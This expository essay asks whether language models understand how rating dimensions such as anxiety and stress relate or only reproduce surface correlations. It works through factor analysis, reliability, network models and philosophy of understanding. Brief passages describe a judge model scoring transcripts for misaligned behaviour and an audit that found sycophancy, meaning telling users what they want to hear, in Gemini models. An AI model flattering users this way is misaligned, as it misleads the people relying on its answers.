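# Do language models understand how rating dimensions relate, or do they reproduce surface correlations?

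## Rating on several dimensions, and what is in dispute

Large language models can rate people, texts and one another. In a rating task, a person or a model scores something numerically on one or more named dimensions, such as anxiety, fluency or warmth. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the answers of 816 people to 20 short personality statements. One person might disagree that she is the life of the party and agree that she has frequent mood swings. It then asked the models to play each person and fill in nine separate questionnaires, including one on anxiety. The models' anxiety scores rose and fell with their other scores in much the same pattern as the real scores had.

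A model could produce this result in several ways. It may have learned from its training text something about what makes people answer as they do. For example, a person prone to negative emotion tends to be moody, tense and easily stressed, so one of these traits is a clue to the rest. That would be a grasp of structure, and Liu and colleagues favour this kind of reading. But the model could also rely on wording, since statements about mood swings and statements about tension use similar words. It might form one overall impression (this person is struggling) and answer everything to fit. Or it might repeat pairings from its training text, since psychologists have written a great deal about personality and anxiety. A surface correlation is an association that a rater can reproduce from wording, general impression or memorised pairings, without a model of what produces it.

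These explanations imply roughly the same scores on familiar questionnaires, so the difference between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants those scores. It matters when the model rates something new. A model that understood why anxiety and stress go together could handle an unfamiliar questionnaire, or a population in which the usual link is weak. If the model only matches words, its scores would be wrong wherever similarity in wording doesn't reflect how the things being measured are related, even though they would look just as orderly.

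### Three settings

The opening case is an example of role-played answering, in which a model gets some of a real person's answers and answers other questions as that person. Pollsters and market researchers use a looser version, giving the model only a description of the respondent. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, John Horton of MIT advises organisations to consider simulating the effects of decisions before making them. But in the Pew Research Center's tests, reported in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups. A correct overall average can hide this error in the relation between group and opinion.

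An LLM judge is a language model that scores texts against stated criteria. Some judging methods score each criterion separately and then combine the scores, which *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) calls multi-trait scoring. The texts may be school essays or transcripts of another model's behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used a judge model to score transcripts for misaligned behaviour in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool for this, Petri, comes with 38 scoring dimensions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept the eight that were relevant to misalignment and distinguished one model from another. If a judge's general impression drives all eight scores, they provide little more information than a single score would.

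When two ratings are correlated, it can be hard to tell whether the qualities are really linked or whether the cause is halo, where a rater's overall impression influences scores that should be separate. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Answers that scored as more sycophantic also tended to score as less truthful, with a correlation of 0.40. One judge gave both scores in a single pass, so the study could not separate a real link in Gemini's behaviour from halo.

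Models also rate themselves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), researchers gave models a pool of 240 items and found five clusters of answers that rose and fell together. The same clusters appeared in each half of the data. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes the opposing view, that such profiles result largely from how they are measured. Self-ratings are also hard to check because there is no agreed list of a model's true traits to compare them with.

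### Correlations and what might lie behind them

Suppose four people answer questionnaires that place them on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Anxiety | Stress | Optimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Dan | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The average on each dimension is 4. A correlation measures how much people who are above average on one dimension tend to be above average on another. The distances from the average are −1, 0, 0 and +1 for anxiety, and −1, −1, +1 and +1 for stress. Multiplying each person's two distances and adding the products gives 2. The squared distances add up to 2 for anxiety and 4 for stress. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 2 × 4, so it is 2 / 2.83, or about 0.71. Correlations run from −1, where one score falls by a fixed amount for every point the other rises, through 0 to +1.

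Doing this for every pair of dimensions produces the correlation matrix:

| | Anxiety | Stress | Optimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety | 1 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| Stress | 0.71 | 1 | −0.71 |
| Optimism | −0.50 | −0.71 | 1 |

The two halves mirror each other, so three dimensions yield three separate numbers. Twenty dimensions yield 190.

Such a pattern may come from a latent factor, an unobserved quality assumed to make several measured scores vary together. Here it might be a general proneness to distress that raises anxiety and stress and lowers optimism. Each dimension has a loading on the factor, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If the dimensions share only this factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for anxiety, 0.7 for stress and −0.6 for optimism would give correlations of 0.56 between anxiety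 and stress, −0.48 between anxiety and optimism, and −0.42 between stress and optimism.

Factor analysis runs the calculation backwards, starting from the correlation matrix and searching for a small number of factors whose loadings come close to reproducing it. In practice, this takes far more than four people. The result is a compact description of the correlations, and it doesn't establish that a factor corresponds to a real quality in people. The scores of a rater with one strong prejudice would also yield a very clean factor.

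Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by applying factor analysis to large sets of personality descriptions. The five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion) and openness, which some questionnaires label intellect or imagination. Liu and colleagues' prompt illustrates each trait with one statement: being the life of the party, sympathising with others' feelings, getting chores done right away, having frequent mood swings, and having a vivid imagination.

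### Noise, and why it weakens correlations

Some of the variation in any set of scores is random. People misread an item, or lose patience near the end. Reliability is the share of the variation that is not random error, from 0 to 1. Researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which uses the fact that items measuring the same thing should rise and fall together. For a questionnaire of k items:

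alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If four items each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 and their answers are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 4 and alpha is 0. If every pair of items correlates at 0.5, the variance of the total rises to 10 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10), or 0.80. In Liu and colleagues' data, alpha averaged 0.75 for people and 0.87 for models.

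A high alpha is not always a good sign, since four paraphrases of one sentence would also produce it. A steady rater is also not necessarily valid, meaning that its scores may not track the quality they are named after. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the style of a claim, and others changed how far it overreached. With cut-offs set to make the judges comparably steady, they correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the overreach.

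Random error pulls correlations towards zero, which is the effect known as attenuation. If anxiety and stress truly correlate at 0.60 and each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75, the correlation that a researcher observes will be about 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. *The reliability paradox* illustrates the problem with laboratory tests of response control, where weak correlations may partly reflect unreliable tests. Charles Spearman's correction undoes the effect:

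true r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

With the numbers above, the true correlation is 0.45 / √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.60. If a model filled in the same questionnaires with reliabilities of 0.87, the same true correlation would produce an observed correlation of 0.52. So a model's correlations can be stronger than people's even when the underlying relation is identical.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated to each other. If an overall impression affects both scores, they share an error that makes the observed correlation too strong instead of too weak. The formula is also unstable when reliability is low. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed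 1.

### Similar wording, and distinct qualities

To estimate how much of a correlation matrix could come from wording, researchers need a measure of how alike two items are. A text embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, produced by a network trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them, treating each list as a vector. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If "I worry a lot" becomes (3, 1) and "I often feel tense" becomes (2, 2), the products add up to 8, the lengths are √10 and √8, and the similarity is 0.89. If "I enjoy parties" becomes (−1, 3), its similarity to the worry item is 0.

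A wording baseline uses only the text of the items to predict how their scores will correlate. But "I am calm" and "I am never calm" can have quite similar embeddings although people answer them in opposite ways. In such cases, the baseline needs the questionnaire's scoring key to get the sign of the correlation right.

Two measures of the same quality should correlate highly, which is called convergent validity. Measures of different qualities should not correlate too highly, and this is called discriminant validity. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who introduced discriminant validity in 1959, insisted on testing for both. In the self-rating study of 25 models, the measures failed the test of convergent validity. The study used direct questions and short scenarios meant to measure the same dimensions, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an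 average correlation of −0.07.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 models to answer a 68-item work survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. To test discriminant validity, they compared the correlations between subscales (groups of items, each meant to measure a different thing) with those inside each subscale. By the conventional cut-off, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales (33%) were too alike to count as distinct in the human answers, compared with an average of 67% in the models' answers. Most of the models distinguished the subscales less well than the human answers did.

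### Agreement on scores and agreement on structure

Go back to the four people, and let two raters estimate their anxiety and stress. Each cell gives anxiety first and stress second.

| | Real scores | Near-miss rater | Backwards rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Ben | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Chloe | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 3 |
| Dan | 5, 5 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Average error | – | 0.25 | 1.5 |
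| Correlation of anxiety with stress | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

The near-miss rater gets six of the eight scores right and misses the other two by one point, yet its anxiety and stress scores are uncorrelated. The backwards rater rates Dan, the most anxious of the four, as the calmest. Its correlation is still perfect, because reversing both dimensions leaves the relation between them unchanged. Its averages and spread of scores are also right, because it assigns the correct set of scores to the wrong people.

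Real models are less extreme, but they also match the correlations between human ratings better than they predict individual people's scores. In the experiment behind the opening case, the models' correlations accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the human ones. But across the five models for which Liu and colleagues list the figures, individuals' predicted and actual scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.44. This weaker fit is not necessarily a failure, because a person's answers to 20 personality questions leave a lot uncertain about their anxiety. But it means that a close match between correlation matrices is no evidence that a model can predict a particular person's scores precisely.

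Correlation matrices can also differ in two ways, pattern and size. A model may get the pattern right, so that the pairs of dimensions with strong human correlations also have strong correlations in its own scores, but get the size wrong. The slope measures size as the increase in the model's correlations for each unit of increase in the human ones. If human correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0.6 in the model's scores, the pattern is intact and the slope is 1.5.

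Many survey simulations check neither kind of agreement, only whether the answers to each question, taken alone, have the right spread across a group. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, point out that a model could estimate support for each of two policies correctly and miss that the supporters of one mostly oppose the other. They compared two ways of making a small model answer as ten demographic groups, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Further training on text by members of each group matched the spread of answers better than simply telling the model which group to represent. But the instructed version came closer to the human pattern of correlations between answers. Its correlation matrix correlated with the human one at 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the trained version. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999, so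 both methods did badly on structure. Given that, and because the test covered a single small model, the reversal is better evidence that the two measures can disagree than that instructions work better than training.

A much larger comparison supports this. Decision models are a recent kind of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale and writes no text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, ran 14 of them on the Lithuanian survey alongside 47 ordinary models. Averaged over respondents, the probabilities came much closer to the human spread of answers than rounded answers did. But 33 of the 47 ordinary models came closer to the human pattern of correlations than any decision model did. A likely reason is that an ordinary model writes all 68 answers in one text, so each can depend on earlier ones, while a decision model produces a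 separate distribution for each item. The two groups also differed in the language of parts of the prompt and in how they sampled answers, and the study could not isolate the cause.

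## Why matching correlations do not identify a mechanism

Even if a language model's correlation matrix matched the human one exactly, the match would not show how the model produced it. Similar wording, one general impression, a memorised table of pairings and a compact model of latent factors could all produce the same correlations.

In a memorised table of correlations, the entry for anxiety and stress has no connection to the entry for anxiety and optimism. A rater with a model of latent factors estimates a few underlying qualities, such as proneness to distress, and works out each score from how strongly those qualities affect it. The correlations follow from the factors, so the rater doesn't need to store them.

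The four explanations predict different things once something changes:

| Source of the scores | Same questions, different words | A group in which stress has little to do with anxiety | A new fact about one dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar wording | Correlations change with the words | No change | Scores move on items that sound like the fact |
| General impression | Little change | No change | All scores move if the fact is flattering or unflattering |
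| Memorised table | Little change, but no entry for an unfamiliar dimension | No change unless the table covers the group | Scores move on every dimension the table pairs with it |
| Latent factors | Little change | Correlations weaken, given information about the group | Other scores move only if the fact is evidence about a shared factor |

No single column separates all four. Rewording mainly exposes a rater that relies on wording. For the change of group, suppose the ratings now describe junior doctors, whose stress comes mostly from long shifts and so reveals little about how prone they are to distress. A rater that works from factors could give stress a lower loading, which would shrink all of stress's correlations together. But without information about the shifts, it would make the same mistake as the others, so failure on a new population counts against a rater only if it had the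 information needed to succeed.

A language model may also use different procedures at different times. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the internal workings of models has made it hard to maintain that they merely imitate. They add that models, unlike people, use many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. One model might score familiar items using memorised pairings and unfamiliar ones using something closer to a factor.

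### Six correlations and what they leave open

A small example shows why the matrix alone can't settle the matter. Take four items, about worry, tension, mood swings and poor sleep. Suppose they share one factor, proneness to distress, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying the loadings of each pair gives six correlations:

| | Tension | Mood swings | Poor sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
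| Worry | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Tension | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mood swings | | | 0.30 |

A single factor leaves a trace in these numbers. Split the four items into two pairs and multiply the correlations of the pairs. There are three ways to do this:

- worry with tension, mood swings with poor sleep: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- worry with mood swings, tension with poor sleep: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- worry with poor sleep, tension with mood swings: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

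The three products are equal because each one multiplies all four loadings together. The difference between two such products is called a tetrad difference. Spearman treated tetrad differences close to zero as the sign of a general factor.

Data can fail this test. If worry correlated with tension at 0.60, mood swings with poor sleep at 0.60, and every other pair at 0.20, the products would be 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04. A clear failure like this is informative because no single factor could produce these correlations.

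A pass is much less informative. A lookup table that stored the six correlations but not the loadings would also pass, because the test uses only those six numbers. A general impression that affected the worry score most and the sleep score least could pass too, because it would act as a single factor.

A rater who uses only the table and a rater who uses the factor also make the same predictions about individual people. Suppose Ana is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average on both worry and tension. Ordinary regression, using only the table, weights worry by 0.36 and tension by 0.22, so it predicts that her mood swings are 0.58 standard deviations above average. A rater with the factor would first estimate Ana's proneness to distress at 0.96, then multiply it by the loading of 0.6, which also gives 0.58.

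A language model could pass the tetrad test without having a factor of its own. Language models learn from text written by people, so if human answers have the one-factor pattern, a model that copied the human correlations one by one would have it too. Passing the test would be good evidence of a factor in a rater that had invented its numbers, because six arbitrary numbers would hardly ever pass.

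### Spearman's factor and Thomson's dice

Psychologists encountered this problem over a century ago in studies of people. Spearman had found that correlations between mental tests form a hierarchy. When the tests are put in the right order, the correlations fall steadily from one corner of the matrix to the other, and each column is close to a multiple of the next. He took this as proof that a general factor affects performance on every test.

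Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, set out to build such a hierarchy from parts that contained no general factor. He used dice to avoid arguments about psychology. Each of ten imaginary tests had a set of dice, and a boy's score on a test was the total of that set. Some dice belonged to several sets, which made the scores correlate. For instance, two tests of 20 and 21 dice with 5 in common should correlate at 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.244. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test only and the other 36 towards between two and five, so no die counted towards all ten tests.

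Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion to the totals. The criterion should equal 1 when the tests share a general factor. It averaged 1.04 for the dice, and 1.01 on a stricter version, although these tests had no general factor. Thomson also calculated the correlations for a second set of tests that did have one, 19 dice common to all ten tests. The two correlation matrices differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

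Thomson wrote that general ability might well exist, but that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish it from overlapping group factors. The obvious weakness is that he had arranged the dice by hand, as he admitted, and such an arrangement might not occur in nature.

Thomson's later theory needed no such arrangement. In it, the mind contains a large stock of small independent influences, called bonds, and each test draws at random on a certain share of them. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out the mathematics. The expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. If worry, tension, mood swings and poor sleep draw on 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the bonds, worry and tension should correlate at √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, and the other five correlations also exactly match those produced by one factor.

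Tredoux sides with Spearman. If any bond can contribute to any test, he argues, then the stock of bonds is just general ability divided into pieces, and the shares are factor loadings. He seems right about what the scores measure, since people with more working bonds would do better on everything. But one quantity and thousands of independent ones are still different mechanisms. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) likewise finds the two models statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works. A language model has billions of adjustable weights, so it could easily be closer to Thomson's picture, with many small associations adding up to scores that look as if a single factor produced them.

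### Factors or networks

In both Spearman's and Thomson's accounts, hidden causes produce the scores. Some psychologists have more recently proposed that the measured things affect one another directly. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, give depression as an example. Sleep problems may cause a loss of energy, which may lower self-esteem, which may lead to brooding and so to more sleep problems. In this account, the symptoms are correlated without an underlying depression that causes them all.

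Epskamp and colleagues proved that latent-factor models and network models can be impossible to tell apart. For yes-or-no answers, a standard family of latent-factor models gives every possible set of answers exactly the same probability as a network model called the Ising model. The models therefore agree on much more than the correlations.

The four items show how this works for continuous scores. The links in such a network are partial correlations, meaning the correlation that remains between two items after allowing for all the others. These links reproduce the six original correlations:

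| | Tension | Mood swings | Poor sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worry | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Tension | | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Mood swings | | | 0.10 |

So a single factor, a lookup table, a large stock of bonds and a network of direct links all fit the same data perfectly.

Two explanations that fit equally well may not be equally believable. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) points out that a constraint with a clear meaning in one framework often has none in the other. In the example, the tetrad differences vanish in a network only if the six links have just the right strengths. A single common factor explains why the differences vanish, while a network theorist would have to treat it as a coincidence. Other constraints favor a network. If worry affects tension, tension affects sleep, and nothing else connects the three, then worry carries no further information about sleep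 once tension is known. A common factor that the items measure imperfectly would leave some correlation between worry and sleep once tension is accounted for, so the absence of that correlation is evidence for a network.

Following the same people over time can also help. *Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism* used a cohort of young people from Zurich to compare two models of mental health problems. In the first, the problems have a common cause, and in the second, they contribute to one another's growth. The second model fitted better, but neither fitted well. On one common index they scored 0.80 and 0.75, while researchers usually want at least 0.90.

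The most direct way to separate the explanations is to change one variable and observe the others. Epskamp and colleagues give the example of insomnia and feelings of worthlessness. In a network where insomnia contributes to those feelings, treating the insomnia should reduce them. If both are only effects of a common cause, a treatment that affects only sleep should leave the feelings unchanged. The correlations before treatment could be the same under both explanations.

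### What "understanding" could add

Liu and colleagues conclude from their role-playing experiment that models have "genuine psychological reasoning capabilities rather than mere semantic pattern matching", partly because the models did much better than a wording baseline. That result is evidence against similar wording as the whole explanation, but not against a memorised table, which would work without similar wording. Even if researchers also ruled out the table, they could disagree about whether what remained counted as reasoning or understanding.

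Some philosophers think that understanding is just a matter of behaving correctly. Michael Dummett held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a person to know the language, whatever its internal mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, cite two later versions of the idea. Robert Brandom equates understanding mathematics with mastering its inferential moves, and says a student shouldn't wait for an inner light to go on. Philipp Koralus says competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. This view is appealing for rating tasks, because if a model's scores were right for every questionnaire and population, it's hard to see what else a psychologist using them would want.

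But nobody ever sees all of that behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann observe that people usually judge competence from a small sample of past performance, often under routine conditions, and that a skill which looks stable may fail when conditions vary. In their view, the concept of understanding exists because of this problem. It refers to a way of organising knowledge that tends to hold up in new situations, and people can check for it without waiting for every situation to arise. Success on nine established questionnaires is also only a small sample of performance.

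A more radical objection is that even a complete record of behaviour would not identify the mechanism. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the person replies, it repeats the process with the conversations that begin with all three sentences. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, which is no evidence that the man is a brilliant player, even though the moves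 are brilliant.

Block's lookup-table machine could never exist in practice. He mentions an estimate that it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. The practical objection hardly applies to rating tasks, where a lookup table is a realistic explanation of a correlation matrix. A table with a row for every possible set of answers to Liu and colleagues' 20 items, each on a five-point scale, would need 5^20 rows, or about 95 trillion, but a table of correlations needs only 190 numbers for the items and another 20 for each dimension it predicts, plus some simple arithmetic.

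Block's argument is a weaker guide to systems that are neither a list of conversations nor a human mind, such as language models, and he offers no rule for classifying them. He accepts that intelligent Martians might process information quite differently from humans, so being unlike a person is not enough to disqualify a machine. He says his own machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but wishes he could explain it more exactly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, denies that the processing matters at all and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour.

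In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as observable language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to convey, which is about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only to predict form never encounters that intent. They imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it gets by with stock praise. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

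Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models handle questions like that easily. Bender and Koller's argument is about training on form alone, though, and developers now also train models on human judgements of their answers and often on images. The newer models' success therefore doesn't refute the argument, but the argument also doesn't apply directly to the models that people use for rating. Even text can contain more than form. Bender and Koller allow that a program's source code may include unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise them would have a partial link to meaning. Questionnaires published with their results look like a psychological counterpart.

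Bender and Koller's conclusion also doesn't settle the question about dimensions, because connecting the word "anxiety" to anxious people is different from working out how anxiety relates to stress and sleep. They accept that a network can learn similarity of meaning from text, though they call it a weak reflection of meaning. Even if they are right that text alone never supplies the connection to anxious people, a model might still have learned from text how anxiety, stress and sleep are related.

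According to Queloz and Beckmann, Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of today's AI models, rejects the contrast between statistics and understanding. He argues that text is a projection of the world, so a system that predicts text well enough must have recovered the facts that produced it. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, for example, the system has to keep track of the lies and motives in that particular story, not just know that butlers are often guilty. On this view, a sufficiently good statistical model of how people describe themselves would contain whatever produces the pattern in their answers, so it would be wrong to call it "mere statistics".

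A model can predict text about anxious people well on average by relying on common associations, because the unusual cases where these fail contribute little to its average error. It may also learn how people write about anxiety, stereotypes included, rather than how anxiety itself is structured. Queloz and Beckmann also question the idea that compressing data means understanding it. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws, but a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by writing them in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann propose that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related. People with such a model can predict details instead of storing them, so compression is a by-product of understanding, though it can also occur without it.

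### Criteria that an experiment can test

People who hold these positions are unlikely to agree on a definition, but for rating tasks they should want much the same experiments. Someone who cares only about competence should want to see it in unfamiliar conditions, and so should someone who shares Block's worry, because a stored table is less likely to cover them. A large enough table could in principle pass any finite set of tests, but it would need new entries for each new item, population and circumstance, and it eventually stops being a plausible account of what a model has learned.

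One thing to look for is whether a few numbers can reproduce many correlations. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) used seven questionnaires with 114 items, which makes 6,441 correlations between items. If each item depended only on its own subscale, 114 loadings and the 120 correlations between the 16 subscales would be enough to reproduce them all. But scores copied from human data would allow the same short description, so a better test is whether the correlations change together. Suppose a model learns that tension in some group of patients is largely a side effect of medication, which halves its loading from 0.7 to 0.35. The correlations of tension with worry, mood swings and poor sleep should fall from 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35 to 0.28, 0.21 and 0.18, while the correlations among those three other items should not change. A model that stores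 each correlation separately would need to learn three new numbers.

Transfer to new items works on the same principle. Suppose we add a fifth item, about feeling overwhelmed, and the rater learns only that it correlates with worry at 0.72. If the five items share one factor, the new item's loading must be 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9, and its correlations with tension, mood swings and poor sleep should be 0.63, 0.54 and 0.45, which the lookup table can't predict because it has no entries for those pairs.

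The new items are informative only if their wording suggests the wrong rating, because a rater that goes by wording will also do well on any item that sounds like an old one. Bender and Koller describe an example from another task. Google's language model BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao then added altered versions of the questions, each with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's performance fell to chance.

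The most demanding criterion is a correct response to interventions. If a rater learns that Ben sleeps badly, it should raise its estimates of his worry and tension somewhat, since poor sleep is a sign of distress. If it also learns that building work next door is keeping him awake, his poor sleep becomes much weaker evidence of distress. A rater with only a table of pairings has one entry for poor sleep and would respond in the same way to both cases. The correct response to the building work depends on whether lost sleep itself makes people tense. If it does, the estimates should still rise a little, but if poor sleep is purely an effect of distress, they should stay where they were before the rater learned about his sleep. An experimenter therefore needs either real data on what happens when people lose sleep or an artificial case whose causes are known by design.

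Researchers can also intervene on the model itself. Liu and colleagues, whose own analyses were mostly observational, call for work that deliberately changes how strongly a model exaggerates correlations. Hsu and colleagues examine models' internal activations and distinguish three possible findings. A probe, a simple statistical model trained on those activations, may recover information about a dimension. The internal directions that stand for different dimensions may be arranged much as the human correlations are. Adding to one of those directions may change the model's answers. Hsu and colleagues report some evidence of each, but they did not show that the models rely on these directions when they answer as a particular person.

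## The earlier dispute about human raters

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists argued over the same question about people. When people rate one another, their ratings form orderly patterns. Some researchers thought these patterns reflected real characteristics of the people being rated, while others thought they came from the raters.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike raised the problem in 1920, using army officers' ratings of men under their command. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge, who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Thorndike attributed these correlations to halo. Saal (1980) counts his research among the first landmarks in the study of ratings.

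Halo could easily produce numbers of this size. If intelligence and physique were unrelated, but both ratings had a loading of 0.71 on the judge's general impression, the ratings would correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.50. But a correlation of 0.51 looks too high only if we assume that clever cadets are not much fitter than the rest. The ratings can't confirm that assumption, which would have to be checked with an intelligence test and physical measurements made by someone who hadn't seen the ratings.

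Theodore Newcomb came closer to having such a check. In a study of boys at a summer camp, published in 1931, observers recorded what the boys did and later rated them on the same behaviours. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, reprint the correlations for five of the behaviours, based on 30 boys. The average correlation across the ten pairs of behaviours was 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the ratings. The correlation between loud expressions of delight or disapproval and how a boy spent the quiet hour was −0.14 in the records and 0.88 in the ratings.

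Newcomb also found that raters agreed almost as much about behaviours that at most one of them had observed, such as making one's bed (0.64), as about behaviours that many had observed, such as lying around (0.71). He concluded that if guesses could agree this well, agreement on the other behaviours was no evidence of accuracy either. Romer and Revelle reply that guessing from observed behaviour is reasonable if boys are fairly consistent, although Newcomb didn't provide the data to check whether the guesses were right. The ratings had some basis in behaviour, since they correlated at 0.41 on average with the recorded frequencies.

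### Five factors among strangers

Warren Norman had found the five-factor structure now called the Big Five in students' ratings of people they knew. In 1966 he and F. T. Passini had students rate one another after only a few minutes together, without having talked. Factor analysis of these ratings produced much the same five factors.

The raters must have already had most of this structure in mind, because they can't have learned it by watching one another. Psychologists call such a set of beliefs about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. Someone who judges a stranger to be friendly because he smiles will probably also rate him as cooperative and good-natured. If every rater does this, the three ratings will form a factor even if none of the strangers is friendly.

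Passini and Norman's result shows that raters can produce the five factors while knowing almost nothing about the people they rate. It leaves open whether the five factors exist in people. Raters may have learned from years of knowing other people that friendly people tend to be cooperative, in which case their ratings of strangers would have the right structure but be wrong about the individuals.

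More recent work suggests that ratings based on little information are also more strongly correlated. *Exploring the Representational Structure of Trait Knowledge Using Perceived Similarity Judgments* (Kim, Young and Anzellotti, 2022) compared ratings of 60 famous people with ratings of 300 unknown people, each described only by one act, such as volunteering at a soup kitchen. The 13 traits were more strongly correlated for the unknown people, and the main influence was whether the act was good or bad. After the researchers removed that influence, a reliable finer structure remained.

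Each participant rated only one trait, so nobody could copy an answer from one scale to the next. The correlations still appeared between the average ratings of different groups of participants. The contrast with famous people may come partly from the choice of acts. The researchers chose 120 of the 300 acts because they were clearly good and another 120 because they were clearly bad, which gave goodness and badness an unusually large role.

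### The systematic distortion hypothesis

In the 1960s and 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade developed a more specific account of where the structure comes from, which they called the systematic distortion hypothesis. In their view, people rating from memory rely on their beliefs about which words are alike, and mistake these for knowledge of which behaviours occur together.

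Suppose an observer watches a family talking and later rates how often each member gave advice and how often each made suggestions. She remembers the mother giving a lot of advice but only vaguely remembers who made suggestions. Advising and suggesting are similar in meaning, so she gives the mother a high rating for both. She remembers little advice from the son, so she gives him two low ratings. Her ratings for advice and suggestions are now correlated, whether or not the people who gave the most advice made the most suggestions. A psychologist who analyses many ratings like these will find a factor and may conclude it is a trait.

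The hypothesis was also a claim about how people think. Shweder compared trait ratings to magical remedies, such as treating ringworm with fowl droppings because the two look alike. He even suggested that normal adults have no concept of correlation. He and D'Andrade denied that stable differences between people are organised into the traits that personality questionnaires are meant to measure, though they didn't deny that such differences exist.

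To test the hypothesis, researchers compare three tables that cover the same categories of behaviour:

- how the behaviours correlate in a record made on the spot
- how they correlate in ratings that the observers later make from memory
- how similar people judge the words for the behaviours to be

Eleven categories, for instance, make 55 pairs, so each table gives a list of 55 numbers. The researcher then correlates the lists with one another. The ratings should resemble the record if memory is accurate, and the judgements of similarity if Shweder and D'Andrade are right.

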